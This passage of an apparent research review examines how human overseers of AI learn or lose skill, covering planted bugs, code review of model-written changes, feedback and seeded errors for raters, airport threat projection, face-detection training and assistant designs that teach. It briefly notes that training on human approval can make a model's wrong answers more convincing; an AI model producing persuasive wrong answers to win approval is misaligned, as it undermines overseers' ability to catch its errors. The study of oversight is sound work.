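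The planted bugs did get students to work on the code. When the first code they received contained a planted bug, 68% edited it themselves before trying another prompt, compared with 45% when the model had made its own mistake. Among students who edited, 92% got the code with planted bugs working before they prompted again, typically by changing four characters, compared with 63% for the model's own mistakes. This isn't a fair comparison of difficulty, because planted bugs were always added to a correct solution, while many of the model's own errors came from a badly specified prompt.

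The study measured what students did, not what they learned, and Pădurean and colleagues name controlled experiments with tests before and after as a next step. Whenever the code failed a test, the system showed students which one, so they always knew that something was wrong. They practised locating and repairing faults, but not noticing that apparently sound work had one, which overseers also need to do. Training with planted errors, like testing with them, would need to include sound work as well.

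Such debugging exercises are at least quick to produce. Checking and editing a set of HypoCompass materials took about 15 minutes, whereas an experienced teaching assistant needed around an hour to write a set from scratch. In a course with 741 students, success rates on BugSpotter's exercises were comparable to those on exercises an instructor had written. This shows that the exercises were suitably difficult, but not that anyone became better at debugging.

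### What programmers learn from reviewing colleagues

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Bacchelli and Bird of how programmers at Microsoft review each other's code. The study found that programmers mainly want code review to catch defects, but that it also spreads knowledge and keeps people aware of what their team is doing.

In *Convergent contemporary software peer review practices*, Rigby and Bird (2013) studied projects at Microsoft and AMD and two projects led by Google. Reviewing increased the number of files a developer knew about by between 66% and 150%, depending on the project. They counted a developer as knowing about a file if the developer had changed it or reviewed a change to it. This measures exposure, and a reviewer who skims a file learns less than one who has to fix it.

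Some of the learning probably comes from talking to the author. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared review comments by humans and AI. Human reviewers often asked questions, such as why a change removed a particular component, and used comments to understand the code and share knowledge as well as to point out defects. AI reviewers concentrated on defects and improvements. On code written by agents, 94.5% of AI reviewers' comments identified a weakness and proposed a correction without asking anything, compared with 31.9% of human reviewers'.

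By asking a question, a reviewer can learn something that isn't in the code, such as a customer's unusual requirement or an approach the team has already tried. When a comment comes with a ready-made fix, the author may still learn from it, but the human reviewer hasn't helped work it out.

### When the author is a model

Reviewers report that this kind of learning has weakened. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. About 320 of those surveyed answered questions on how their reviewing had changed since AI began writing code.

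| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| My reviewing has shifted to higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Reviewing feels less like a chance to mentor the author | 62% | 19% |
| Reviewing leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| Reviewing is less valuable for learning new coding approaches | 50% | 28% |
| Reviewing is less valuable for maintaining my understanding of the codebase | 43% | 38% |

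The last result is too close to be conclusive, so developers may still be learning about their own product from reviews even if they pick up fewer techniques. One interviewee was reluctant to hand reviewing over to an agent for this reason. The shift to design could also mean that reviewers are learning different things, not just learning less. But these are opinions, and nobody tested the developers' skills. Earlier findings about students who misjudged their own learning are a reason not to rely too heavily on these opinions.

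Two changes could explain the reported decline. The first is that the human author often has less to teach. Developers said, by 49% to 26%, that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change. When one interviewee asked authors why they had done something, they answered that the AI had done it and they had left it that way. The reviewer could ask the model instead, and *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) found that knowledge transfer occurs when a programmer works with an AI assistant. But a model can give a plausible reason for a choice without information about the customer or the earlier failed attempt, and the reviewer may not be able to tell that this information was missing.

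Reviewers also have more to read. In the survey, 60% of developers said that changes were too large more often, while 13% said less often. Similarly, 47% said that their reviews fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, while 19% said less often. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a week to read sixteen changes, or half an hour each. If the number of changes doubles, the reviewer sees more faults in a week but has only fifteen minutes for each change. That may be enough time to approve or reject it, but too little to work out why a subtle fault occurs.

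*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports similar problems from interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at one company. One called their understanding of code they hadn't written "very surface level", and had spent a surprisingly long time working out how to change a font size. Others complained that an agent asked to fix one thing may alter several, so they had to review everything again. Another developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go.

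That developer had read all the code and may have learned some Go from it. But reading code that looks correct without being able to say what would make it wrong is closer to approving it than to explaining it. Another developer in the study reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions that rely on someone knowing exactly how the code works. Expecting questions from colleagues may be a good reason to read code for understanding, whoever wrote it.

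Many reviewers now also give part of the critique to AI. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked about using AI in reviews, 79% used it to understand a change, 46% had it write comments and chose which to post, and 23% let it post comments automatically. If the AI has already located and explained a fault, the reviewer only has to accept or reject the explanation. Judging it can still be demanding, and 89% of developers who responded to AI comments had checked whether they were valid. But a reviewer who always starts from the AI's critique gets less practice at finding faults that the AI missed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* makes a similar prediction about junior developers who let a chatbot explain a complicated change instead of analysing it themselves.

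Some people would rather drop human review altogether. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, and Newman and colleagues quote a company telling its agents that people must not review the code. If dropping review works, what reviewers used to learn from it will matter less for code quality. But the company would still need people who could recognise when this approach had stopped working, and they would have to practise some other way.

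### What people who rate outputs probably learn

Someone who spends months choosing the better of two answers judges a lot but explains very little. They probably become faster and more consistent at applying the rating guidelines, and they may come to recognise a model's habits. There is much less reason to expect them to get better at writing answers, since choosing doesn't require them to write any. The people who fact-checked Gemini's sentences did improve with practice, but their work included searching for evidence, which is closer to explaining, and they may just have become more familiar with the labels. To find out what raters learn, researchers would need to give them occasional unaided tests over months, both on finding errors in unfamiliar work and on doing the task.

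In the meantime, it seems reasonable to have raters write a full critique of some cases before they see the AI's critique. These should include sound cases, where raters would explain what they checked and why it holds up. As with first attempts, choosing only some cases limits the extra work. Raters should sometimes repair the output too, because a failed repair can reveal that their explanation was wrong. Unchecked critiques are riskier, since a rater who confidently explains a fault that isn't there may go on to see it in other outputs too.

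## Telling overseers when they were right or wrong

Overseers can repeat the same mistake for months if nobody tells them about it. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested how much seeing the right answers helps. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and asked which was human. A randomly chosen group saw the correct answer after each of 17 pairs, while the others saw their results only at the end. People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people without it and 50% expected from guessing.

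Participants without feedback didn't improve, while in the feedback group the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair of passages. Many participants seem to have assumed that the passage that was easier to read was written by a human. Without feedback, their odds of being right were about eight times higher when this assumption was true than when it was false. With feedback, they were about three times higher, so seeing the answers probably weakened the assumption.

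Both groups were about equally confident on average. But the most confident answers were usually right in the feedback group and wrong more than half the time in the group without feedback. Confidence didn't clearly rise during the session in either group, so the experiment shows only that misplaced confidence can persist despite practice. Finding out whether it also grows over years of work requires research on experts.

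### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to settle their disagreement about when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions were often very good. They agreed that two conditions must be met. The work must contain regular patterns, so that some available cue indicates what is going on, and people must have the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

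Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and they soon found out whether they were right. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's current price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted its future price.

People can feel like experts without meeting either condition. Some of their judgments turn out right by luck, and their confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. An overseer who has read thousands of coherent answers may therefore become more confident in their verdicts without becoming more accurate.

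Whether AI oversight meets the first condition depends on the job. A command that deletes a folder looks much the same every time, whereas a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Training models on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing, so such cues may become even less useful. A model's behavior can also change with each update. Cues from the subject matter should last longer, since a dose that is dangerous for a child remains dangerous whichever model the overseer is checking.

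The second condition is harder to meet. Overseers get plenty of practice, but a rater who compares two answers may never find out which was correct. Feedback can also be good for one kind of error and absent for another. A code reviewer hears within minutes that a program has crashed, but might not hear about a security hole for years, if ever. Kahneman and Klein call the result "fractionated expertise". For example, auditors may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. Neither the expert nor an observer can easily tell where the skill ends, so a reviewer who is good at catching bugs that cause crashes may be overconfident about security.

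Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A milder version could happen in AI oversight. If a developer trains a model on a rater's choices, its later answers will suit that rater better, and the rater could easily mistake this for evidence that the choices were right.

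### The mistakes that reviewers don't hear about

Even reviewers who get feedback usually get it on only some of their verdicts. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of which contain an error. They catch 12, miss 8 and don't reject any sound work. Somebody has to repair the 12 rejected outputs, so the reviewer learns that all 12 rejections were right. Their record looks perfect, although they missed 40% of the errors.

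Real reviewers also reject some sound work, and they are likely to find out, because the author objects or the task stalls. Nobody objects when a reviewer approves something faulty, at least until it causes trouble. Everyday feedback could therefore teach reviewers to reject less often, even when they are already too lenient.

An employer could look for the errors the reviewer missed by having someone audit a random tenth of the 988 approved outputs. On average, this would find 0.8 of the 8 missed errors, and there is about a 43% chance that it would find none. The auditor would have to check around 124 outputs, on average, to find one mistake that the reviewer could learn from.

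Seeded errors provide many more. If the employer adds 50 outputs with errors as hard to find as the natural ones, the reviewer will catch about 30 and miss about 20. The software can then show them each miss with an explanation. This adds only 5% to the outputs they review, though someone has to create the errors and make sure nobody uses the faulty outputs.

The calculation depends on the planted errors being equally hard. If they were easy enough for the reviewer to catch 90% of them, there would be only 5 misses to learn from, and the high score might make the reviewer overconfident. Audits are still worth doing because they can find errors that nobody thought to plant, and they show how often reviewers miss real ones. The employer can then model the next set of planted errors on the misses that auditors find.

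### Where the right answer comes from

Feedback requires some way of deciding which verdicts were correct. The table gives a rough comparison of the main options.

| Source of the answer | Speed | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later outcomes | Days to years | Low, if someone records them | Sound work can fail for other reasons, and faulty work can get lucky |
| Automated tests | Seconds to hours | High to write, low to run | They miss whatever nobody thought to test |
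| Expert adjudication | Hours to weeks | High | Experts disagree and have blind spots |
| Agreement with peers | Minutes to days | Moderate | Peers may share a mistake |
| Agreement with an AI | Seconds | Very low | The AI may be wrong in just the cases that need a human |

For code, tests can give quick feedback on many errors, and experts can concentrate on what the tests don't cover. For a contract or a medical recommendation, the outcome may take too long to appear, so the employer will probably have to pay experts to judge a sample of cases. The experts should do this without seeing the reviewer's verdict or the AI's, because they may defer to a verdict they have seen.

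Telling overseers whether they agreed with other people can cause mis-skilling, though this feedback is easy to provide. If Milička and colleagues had told participants whether they agreed with the majority instead of whether they were right, the feedback would often have rewarded them for assuming that easy-to-read text had a human author, because so many of them believed this. Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking their peers, but Kahneman and Klein add that there must be evidence that the peers' consensus reflects objective success.

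Agreement with an AI can be a worse standard for feedback, because overseers are there to catch the AI's mistakes. The AI rater was more accurate overall than the people who fact-checked Gemini's sentences, so its feedback might have helped them on average. But on the sentences where it was least confident, they were right about 11 percentage points more often than it was, so it would have contradicted a correct human verdict in at least a tenth of those cases. People who learned from this feedback could become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. This is an inference from accuracy figures, not a measured effect on learning, but it is a good reason not to use an AI's uncertain verdicts to tell overseers whether they were right.

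### What makes feedback useful

Feedback can make people perform worse even when it is correct. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 effect sizes and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative. They argue that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. By this account, a contract reviewer should benefit more from hearing that they overlooked a clause that lets the supplier keep the deposit than from hearing that they ranked 38th out of 50 reviewers. Hearing their rank might even make them worse at reviewing.

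General statistics may also fail to change how people judge individual cases. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He learned from the training school's results that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt sure he understood each new candidate. An overseer who hears only that their accuracy was 70% last month may react the same way, because they can't tell from that number which of their beliefs were wrong.

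Experts often can't explain to novices how they do their work. When researchers first asked the nurses how they recognised infected babies, the nurses couldn't say. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) then questioned them about specific incidents and uncovered a range of cues. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for newcomers. A senior code reviewer could similarly go through particular faults with a junior colleague and point out what first raised suspicion, instead of writing general advice.

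In research on spotting AI-generated content, examples have also worked better than general advice. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-generated text in which written instructions, annotated examples and annotated pairs of texts all improved people's performance somewhat, but only the improvement from examples was statistically significant. Bray and colleagues (2023) told people which flaws to look for in AI-generated faces, and reminded some of them throughout the test. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 51% for people without training, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

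Novices then need to use what they have learned. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues (2011), which found that medical trainees learned specific skills better from simulation with deliberate practice than from traditional clinical training. Deliberate practice means working repeatedly on a defined weakness, with feedback. Seeded errors let overseers practice this way. A reviewer who keeps missing faulty access checks can get twenty of them in a week instead of waiting for them to turn up. But as Gan and Gan point out, exercises may not reproduce the full range of cases in ordinary work, and an employer has to check this for each task.

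### Weapons planted in airport luggage

Airports have used seeded errors on a large scale for years. Screeners have to look for weapons that almost never appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a research review, describes how people detect fewer targets when only 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there.

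Screeners also have to learn to recognize objects in X-ray images, where many look very different. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have found that screeners need computer-based training to become good at detection and to stay good at it. International regulations therefore require initial and periodic training.

Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that projecting fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags also makes weapons seem less rare and gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise almost never get. At the airport the researchers studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected weapons. They would probably catch fewer real ones, since some of the projections look artificial.

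It is difficult to know how much this teaches them. One study found that detection rose more at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't, but airports that adopt new technology may also differ in other ways. The authorities also keep performance data secret. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea in the laboratory. Students looked for a T among similar-looking Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. They found more of these rare Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and circled that T after the student answered.

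The benefit didn't extend to targets that the researchers never planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os, but the extra displays contained only one of those letters, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. When the researchers planted one letter four times as often as the other, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the more frequent letter. Reviewers whose employer plants only security bugs might therefore improve only at finding security bugs.

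Feedback also wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Planting extra targets helped students find the more common letter even without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra targets worked mainly by making the letter seem less rare. For the less common letter, only students who got feedback improved, and that result was barely statistically significant. The students who got feedback were more accurate overall, but their advantage wasn't clearly larger in the block with feedback, so they may have been better at the task already.

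Searching for letters is much simpler than reviewing an AI's work, and participants already knew what a T looks like. The experiments therefore show that planted targets can keep people looking, but not that they teach people to recognise an unfamiliar fault. Becker and colleagues measured the benefit while they were still planting targets, and it might fade when the planting stops. An employer who wants reviewers to learn from planted errors should explain each miss and later test the reviewers on new errors of the same kind. Reviewers who missed an error because they had stopped looking may need more frequent planted errors instead of an explanation.

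### Brief training to recognise AI-generated content

Several recent studies have tested whether a few minutes of explanation and feedback can teach people to recognise AI-generated content. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, trained 524 people to tell AI-generated faces from photographs. Each person was tested on faces from one of five image generators. Some watched a five-minute video about flaws common to all five generators and answered ten practice questions. Others watched a shorter video about their own generator and answered five practice questions. The software explained the correct answer after every practice question.

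The table shows how often people were right when they judged one face at a time.

| Image generator | General training, before and after | Specific training, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

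General training made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion's images, probably because it taught them to look for flaws that this generator rarely produces. Training on the generator that made the images helped in every case. The newest generators weren't the hardest to detect, because their faces often looked too perfect, and even untrained people could notice this.

Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test, and their accuracy hadn't fallen significantly. This is encouraging, but a third of the original group didn't return, and part of the test repeated images that the returning participants had already seen. The experiment also had no untrained group, so some of the original improvement may have come from taking the test twice.

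Training can also make people too suspicious. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), people became nearly 20 percentage points better at identifying AI-generated faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect. An expert gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute talk with 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones, and warned them not to rely too heavily on any single clue. Their accuracy rose from 72% to about 81%, mostly because they mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. This experiment also lacked an untrained group, and with so few analysts the true gain could be between about 3 and 15 points.

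Some people may still not be good enough after training. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five minutes of training with feedback to ordinary people and to "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Without training, ordinary people did worse than chance because they tended to judge AI-generated faces as more real than photographs. Training raised them only to chance, which is of no practical use. Super-recognizers improved by a similar amount, but from around chance to clearly above it. An employer who looked only at the improvement might give the job to both groups, even though only the super-recognizers could do it.

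Overseers usually already know that an AI produced the work, and they have to judge its quality. A strange earring on a face is also easier to point to than a weak argument. Overseers, too, can probably learn a particular model's flaws quickly from explained examples, but these lessons may mislead them about another model. Unlike the general public, they often know which model they are reviewing, so their employer can train them on that model's mistakes. The employer should test them again when the model changes, in case they are still looking for the old model's mistakes.

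## AI assistance that teaches the overseer

Unlike feedback, AI assistance usually reaches overseers before they have given a verdict, and it can do so much of the judging that they get little practice. For example, an AI system might give someone checking a health article a finished verdict, or only suggest where to look. The person could reach the same correct conclusion either way but learn very different amounts.

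### What each kind of help leaves to the overseer

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of an article claiming that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The trial doesn't show whether the drink helps people who don't train, so the evidence is insufficient. The table compares ways an assistant could help someone check the claim.

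| Kind of help | Example | Thinking left to the overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | "The evidence is insufficient." | None, unless the overseer chooses to check |
| Verdict with reasons | "Insufficient, because the trial studied athletes." | Checking that the reason is true and justifies the verdict |
| Critique | "The trial studied only trained athletes." | Deciding whether this flaw matters and whether there are others |
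| Two opposing arguments | One stresses that the trial was randomised, the other that it studied athletes | Deciding which argument bears on the claim |
| Question | "Which change to the trial would make it support the claim?" | Finding the flaw and working out what would repair it |
| Hint | "Look at who took part." | Noticing the mismatch and seeing why it matters |

Trattner calls a task "copyable" if a person can get it right by repeating the assistant's correct verdict. The question in the table isn't copyable, because the verdict doesn't contain the answer. An employer could therefore show overseers the AI's verdict and still get them to examine the evidence, by asking a question the verdict doesn't answer.

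Copying the assistant is sensible if it is nearly always right, and a warning that it makes mistakes may not deter people for long. Trattner models a person's estimate of the assistant's reliability as (κρ₀ + m)/(κ + n), where ρ₀ is the reliability stated in the warning, *m* is the number of correct verdicts among the *n* seen so far, and κ is the weight the person gives the warning, measured in verdicts. Suppose a company tells reviewers that an assistant is right 80% of the time, and they give this as much weight as ten verdicts. After 30 correct verdicts in a row, their estimate is (10 × 0.8 + 30)/40, or 95%. The theory predicts that they will then check less and learn less, even if somebody explains the correct answer every time. Only simulations support the theory so far, and Trattner accepts that it may not fit novices, who can learn a lot from reading worked examples.

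Explanations can help if they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to the page that describes the trial's participants would therefore be more useful than a long argument. But in other research the paper cites, partial solutions did less than complete ones to stop people relying on wrong answers, so giving people less isn't automatically safer.

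A general chatbot can provide any of these kinds of help, so its effect depends largely on what people ask for. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

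The second fractions experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* had a similar result. People who asked for hints did better afterwards than those who asked for answers, although the two groups had scored about the same on a short, easy test beforehand. In both experiments people chose how to use the AI, so better learners may simply have asked better questions.

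### Choosing what to show someone who is learning

An assistant can also help by selecting the information people see. But the most informative fact may be one they don't yet understand. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models this problem mathematically. A person predicts an outcome from several features, such as medical test results. Each feature has a true weight *a*, and the person believes its weight is *h*. An algorithm that knows both numbers chooses which features to show, and the person then makes the prediction.

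The features are independent and on the same scale. If the person is right about the average case, their expected squared error is:

error = sum of a² over hidden features + sum of (a − h)² over shown features

Suppose a is a feature's true weight and h is the weight a person gives it. Hiding the feature adds a² to the prediction error because the prediction ignores something relevant. Showing it adds (a − h)² because the person misreads it. Showing it therefore helps only if the person weights it in the right direction and by less than twice the true amount.

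This creates a trade-off between informativeness and divergence, the gap between the person's beliefs and the truth. In one of the paper's examples, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but a doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The doctor's error is 0.14 with no tests and 0.2525 with all three. The best choice for a single patient is to hide the most informative test and show the other two, which reduces the error to 0.0925.

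If the doctor learns from experience, performance now also trades off against performance later. Suppose using a test once teaches the doctor its true weight. Showing all three tests then produces an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards, while hiding the most informative test produces an error of 0.09 for every patient. By the third patient, showing all three has produced less total error. Noti and colleagues call this the "fixed vs. growth mindset" trade-off.

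The result depends on how much weight the algorithm gives to future errors, which is set by a number δ between 0 and 1. An error on the next case counts δ times as much as an error now, one on the case after that counts δ² times as much, and so on. This is equivalent to assuming that the person has a 1 − δ chance of stopping use of the tool after each case.

Code review can illustrate the paper's two-feature example. A tool can show a reviewer one of two facts about each code change, and the reviewer predicts how risky the change is. The amount of deleted code has a true weight of 1, but the reviewer thinks deletions make a change safer and gives it a weight of −0.5. The number of files affected has a true weight of 0.4, which the reviewer overestimates at 0.75.

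- Showing the deletions gives a first error of 0.4² + (1 + 0.5)² = 2.41.
- Showing the number of files gives a first error of 1² + (0.4 − 0.75)² = 1.1225.

Showing the deletions costs 1.2875 more on the first change. If the reviewer learns the true weight from a single use, the error then falls to 0.16, compared with 1 for a reviewer who sees only the number of files. That saves 0.84 on every later change, so teaching is the better choice when:

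1.2875 < 0.84 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.84 × δ/(1 − δ)

This holds if δ is above about 0.61. Slower learners require more patience, as the paper's formula shows when applied to the same numbers.

| Share of the reviewer's misjudgment left after each use | Patience needed (δ) | Average number of changes this represents | When teaching pulls ahead if all errors count equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
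| None | 0.61 | 2.5 | Third change |
| 50% | 0.67 | 3.0 | Fourth change |
| 90% | 0.89 | 9.1 | Thirteenth change |

Even a slow learner is worth teaching if they will review a few dozen changes, as most code reviewers do. In an emergency, only the next decision matters, so the tool should show what the person already understands.

Noti and colleagues also prove that the algorithm can always do best by showing the same features throughout. This differs from ordinary teaching, which usually starts with easy material, because the proof assumes that people learn each feature separately and that every use brings them closer to the truth. Real overseers get closer to the truth only if they receive good feedback. In the model, skill also matters only because it improves later decisions made with the tool, so a company that wants its overseers to cope when the tool is wrong or missing has more reason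 to teach them than these numbers indicate.

### Why deciding first may not be enough

Cognitive forcing is meant to get people to think without changing what the AI offers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to name an alternative first. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that forcing features, such as having to answer first, reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

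Forcing features don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such features failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. They failed particularly among people low in "need for cognition" (a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking), who presumably most need prompting to think.

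Resisting a wrong answer is also different from learning to find the right one. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation. When they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, they learned no more than people who heard only whether they were right. They may have had little reason to study the explanation once they had the answer.

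This complicates the advice to attempt a task before seeing the AI's answer, because learning also depends on what the person sees after the attempt. In the same experiments, people did learn from a correct explanation shown after they had given their own answer. So after a reviewer records a first verdict, a tool could show the relevant evidence before the AI's conclusion, and give the full explanation only when the correct verdict is known.

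### Explaining why the obvious answer is wrong

Another approach is to improve the AI's explanations. Ordinary explanations list the reasons for the AI's answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations that instead compare the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have given.

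Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, which may build muscle better, but that Pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a model trained on the answers of people who had worked without AI.

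Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The scores below are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help with the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, unaided |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, after they had given it | 43% |
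| Contrast with the likely human answer | 47% |

The contrast with the likely human answer beat the ordinary explanation by eight points, or less than half a question out of five, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It wasn't clearly better than the contrast with people's own answers, but people liked the contrast with their own answers less, perhaps because it kept telling them they were wrong.

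The group without AI was easy to beat because its members learned almost nothing from practice alone. They got 31% right during the 14 questions and 32% afterwards. By contrast, the programmers who learned Trio without AI could learn from instructions, web search and their own error messages. The unaided test also came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

The bigger problem for oversight is that contrastive explanations didn't help people notice the AI's mistakes. People followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 59% of the time if they had answered first. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that when people have committed to an answer, an explanation of why it is worse can be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of committing. Such an explanation might also teach them the AI's mistake.

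Employers could avoid much of this risk by using contrastive explanations on adjudicated cases, where the answer being explained is known to be correct. A company with records of past reviews could find the most common wrong verdict on a certain kind of contract clause and explain to reviewers why it is wrong.

### Training an assistant to teach

Instead of designing the help themselves, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had an algorithm work out which kind to give. In a similar exercise task, the assistant could offer nothing, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received a random mixture. They then used reinforcement learning, which searches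 for the actions that earn the most reward, to derive policies for choosing the help. The reward was:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later answer a related question correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 produces a policy aimed at immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 produces one aimed at learning.

The learning policy was more likely to give people low in need for cognition an explanation without a recommendation, or to give them help only if they pressed the button, than it was for other people. People low in need for cognition pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it, so they often received no help when it was available on demand.

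The researchers tested the policies on new participants, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both experiments, the accuracy policy led to more correct answers than always showing a recommendation with an explanation, for people high and low in need for cognition. But the algorithm had data on when the AI's answer was wrong, which a real assistant wouldn't have, and it often withheld help in those cases.

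The learning policy was much less successful. It taught more than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only to people low in need for cognition. It did not significantly beat always showing a recommendation with an explanation in either experiment. Buçinca and colleagues partly blame the explanations, which gave facts about exercises but did not show how to weigh one goal against another. The second experiment also had only 15 practice questions, down from 21. The advantage seen only in the first experiment could equally be chance.

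The second experiment also tested a policy of always giving explanations without recommendations. People low in need for cognition learned more from this than from recommendations with explanations, but they also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. The explanations in those cases were true but irrelevant, and people may have thought about them carefully and drawn the wrong conclusion. So an employer can't assume that a tool that helps people learn also protects them from its errors.

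### A month of discussing the news with a chatbot

These experiments each lasted a single session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed these items with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the correct answer. Afterwards, they judged the same items again, then judged new ones without the chatbot.

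The chatbot raised accuracy on the news items under discussion by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling real from fake, because a greater willingness to believe the news should have led them to accept more of the real items too.

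It is less clear that they lost a skill. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance (confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). People may have been tired after the conversations, or still in the habit of leaving the checking to the chatbot. No group judged the news without the chatbot, so harder items in the later sessions could also explain some of the decline. The study does show that three sessions of expert-sounding correction brought no measurable improvement, although eighteen participants went from doubting the chatbot to believing it had taught them something.

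Participants had little reason to learn. The chatbot was designed to persuade them, and it was almost always right because the researchers had already removed the news items it got wrong. Trattner would expect people to check such an assistant least. When participants' first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations.

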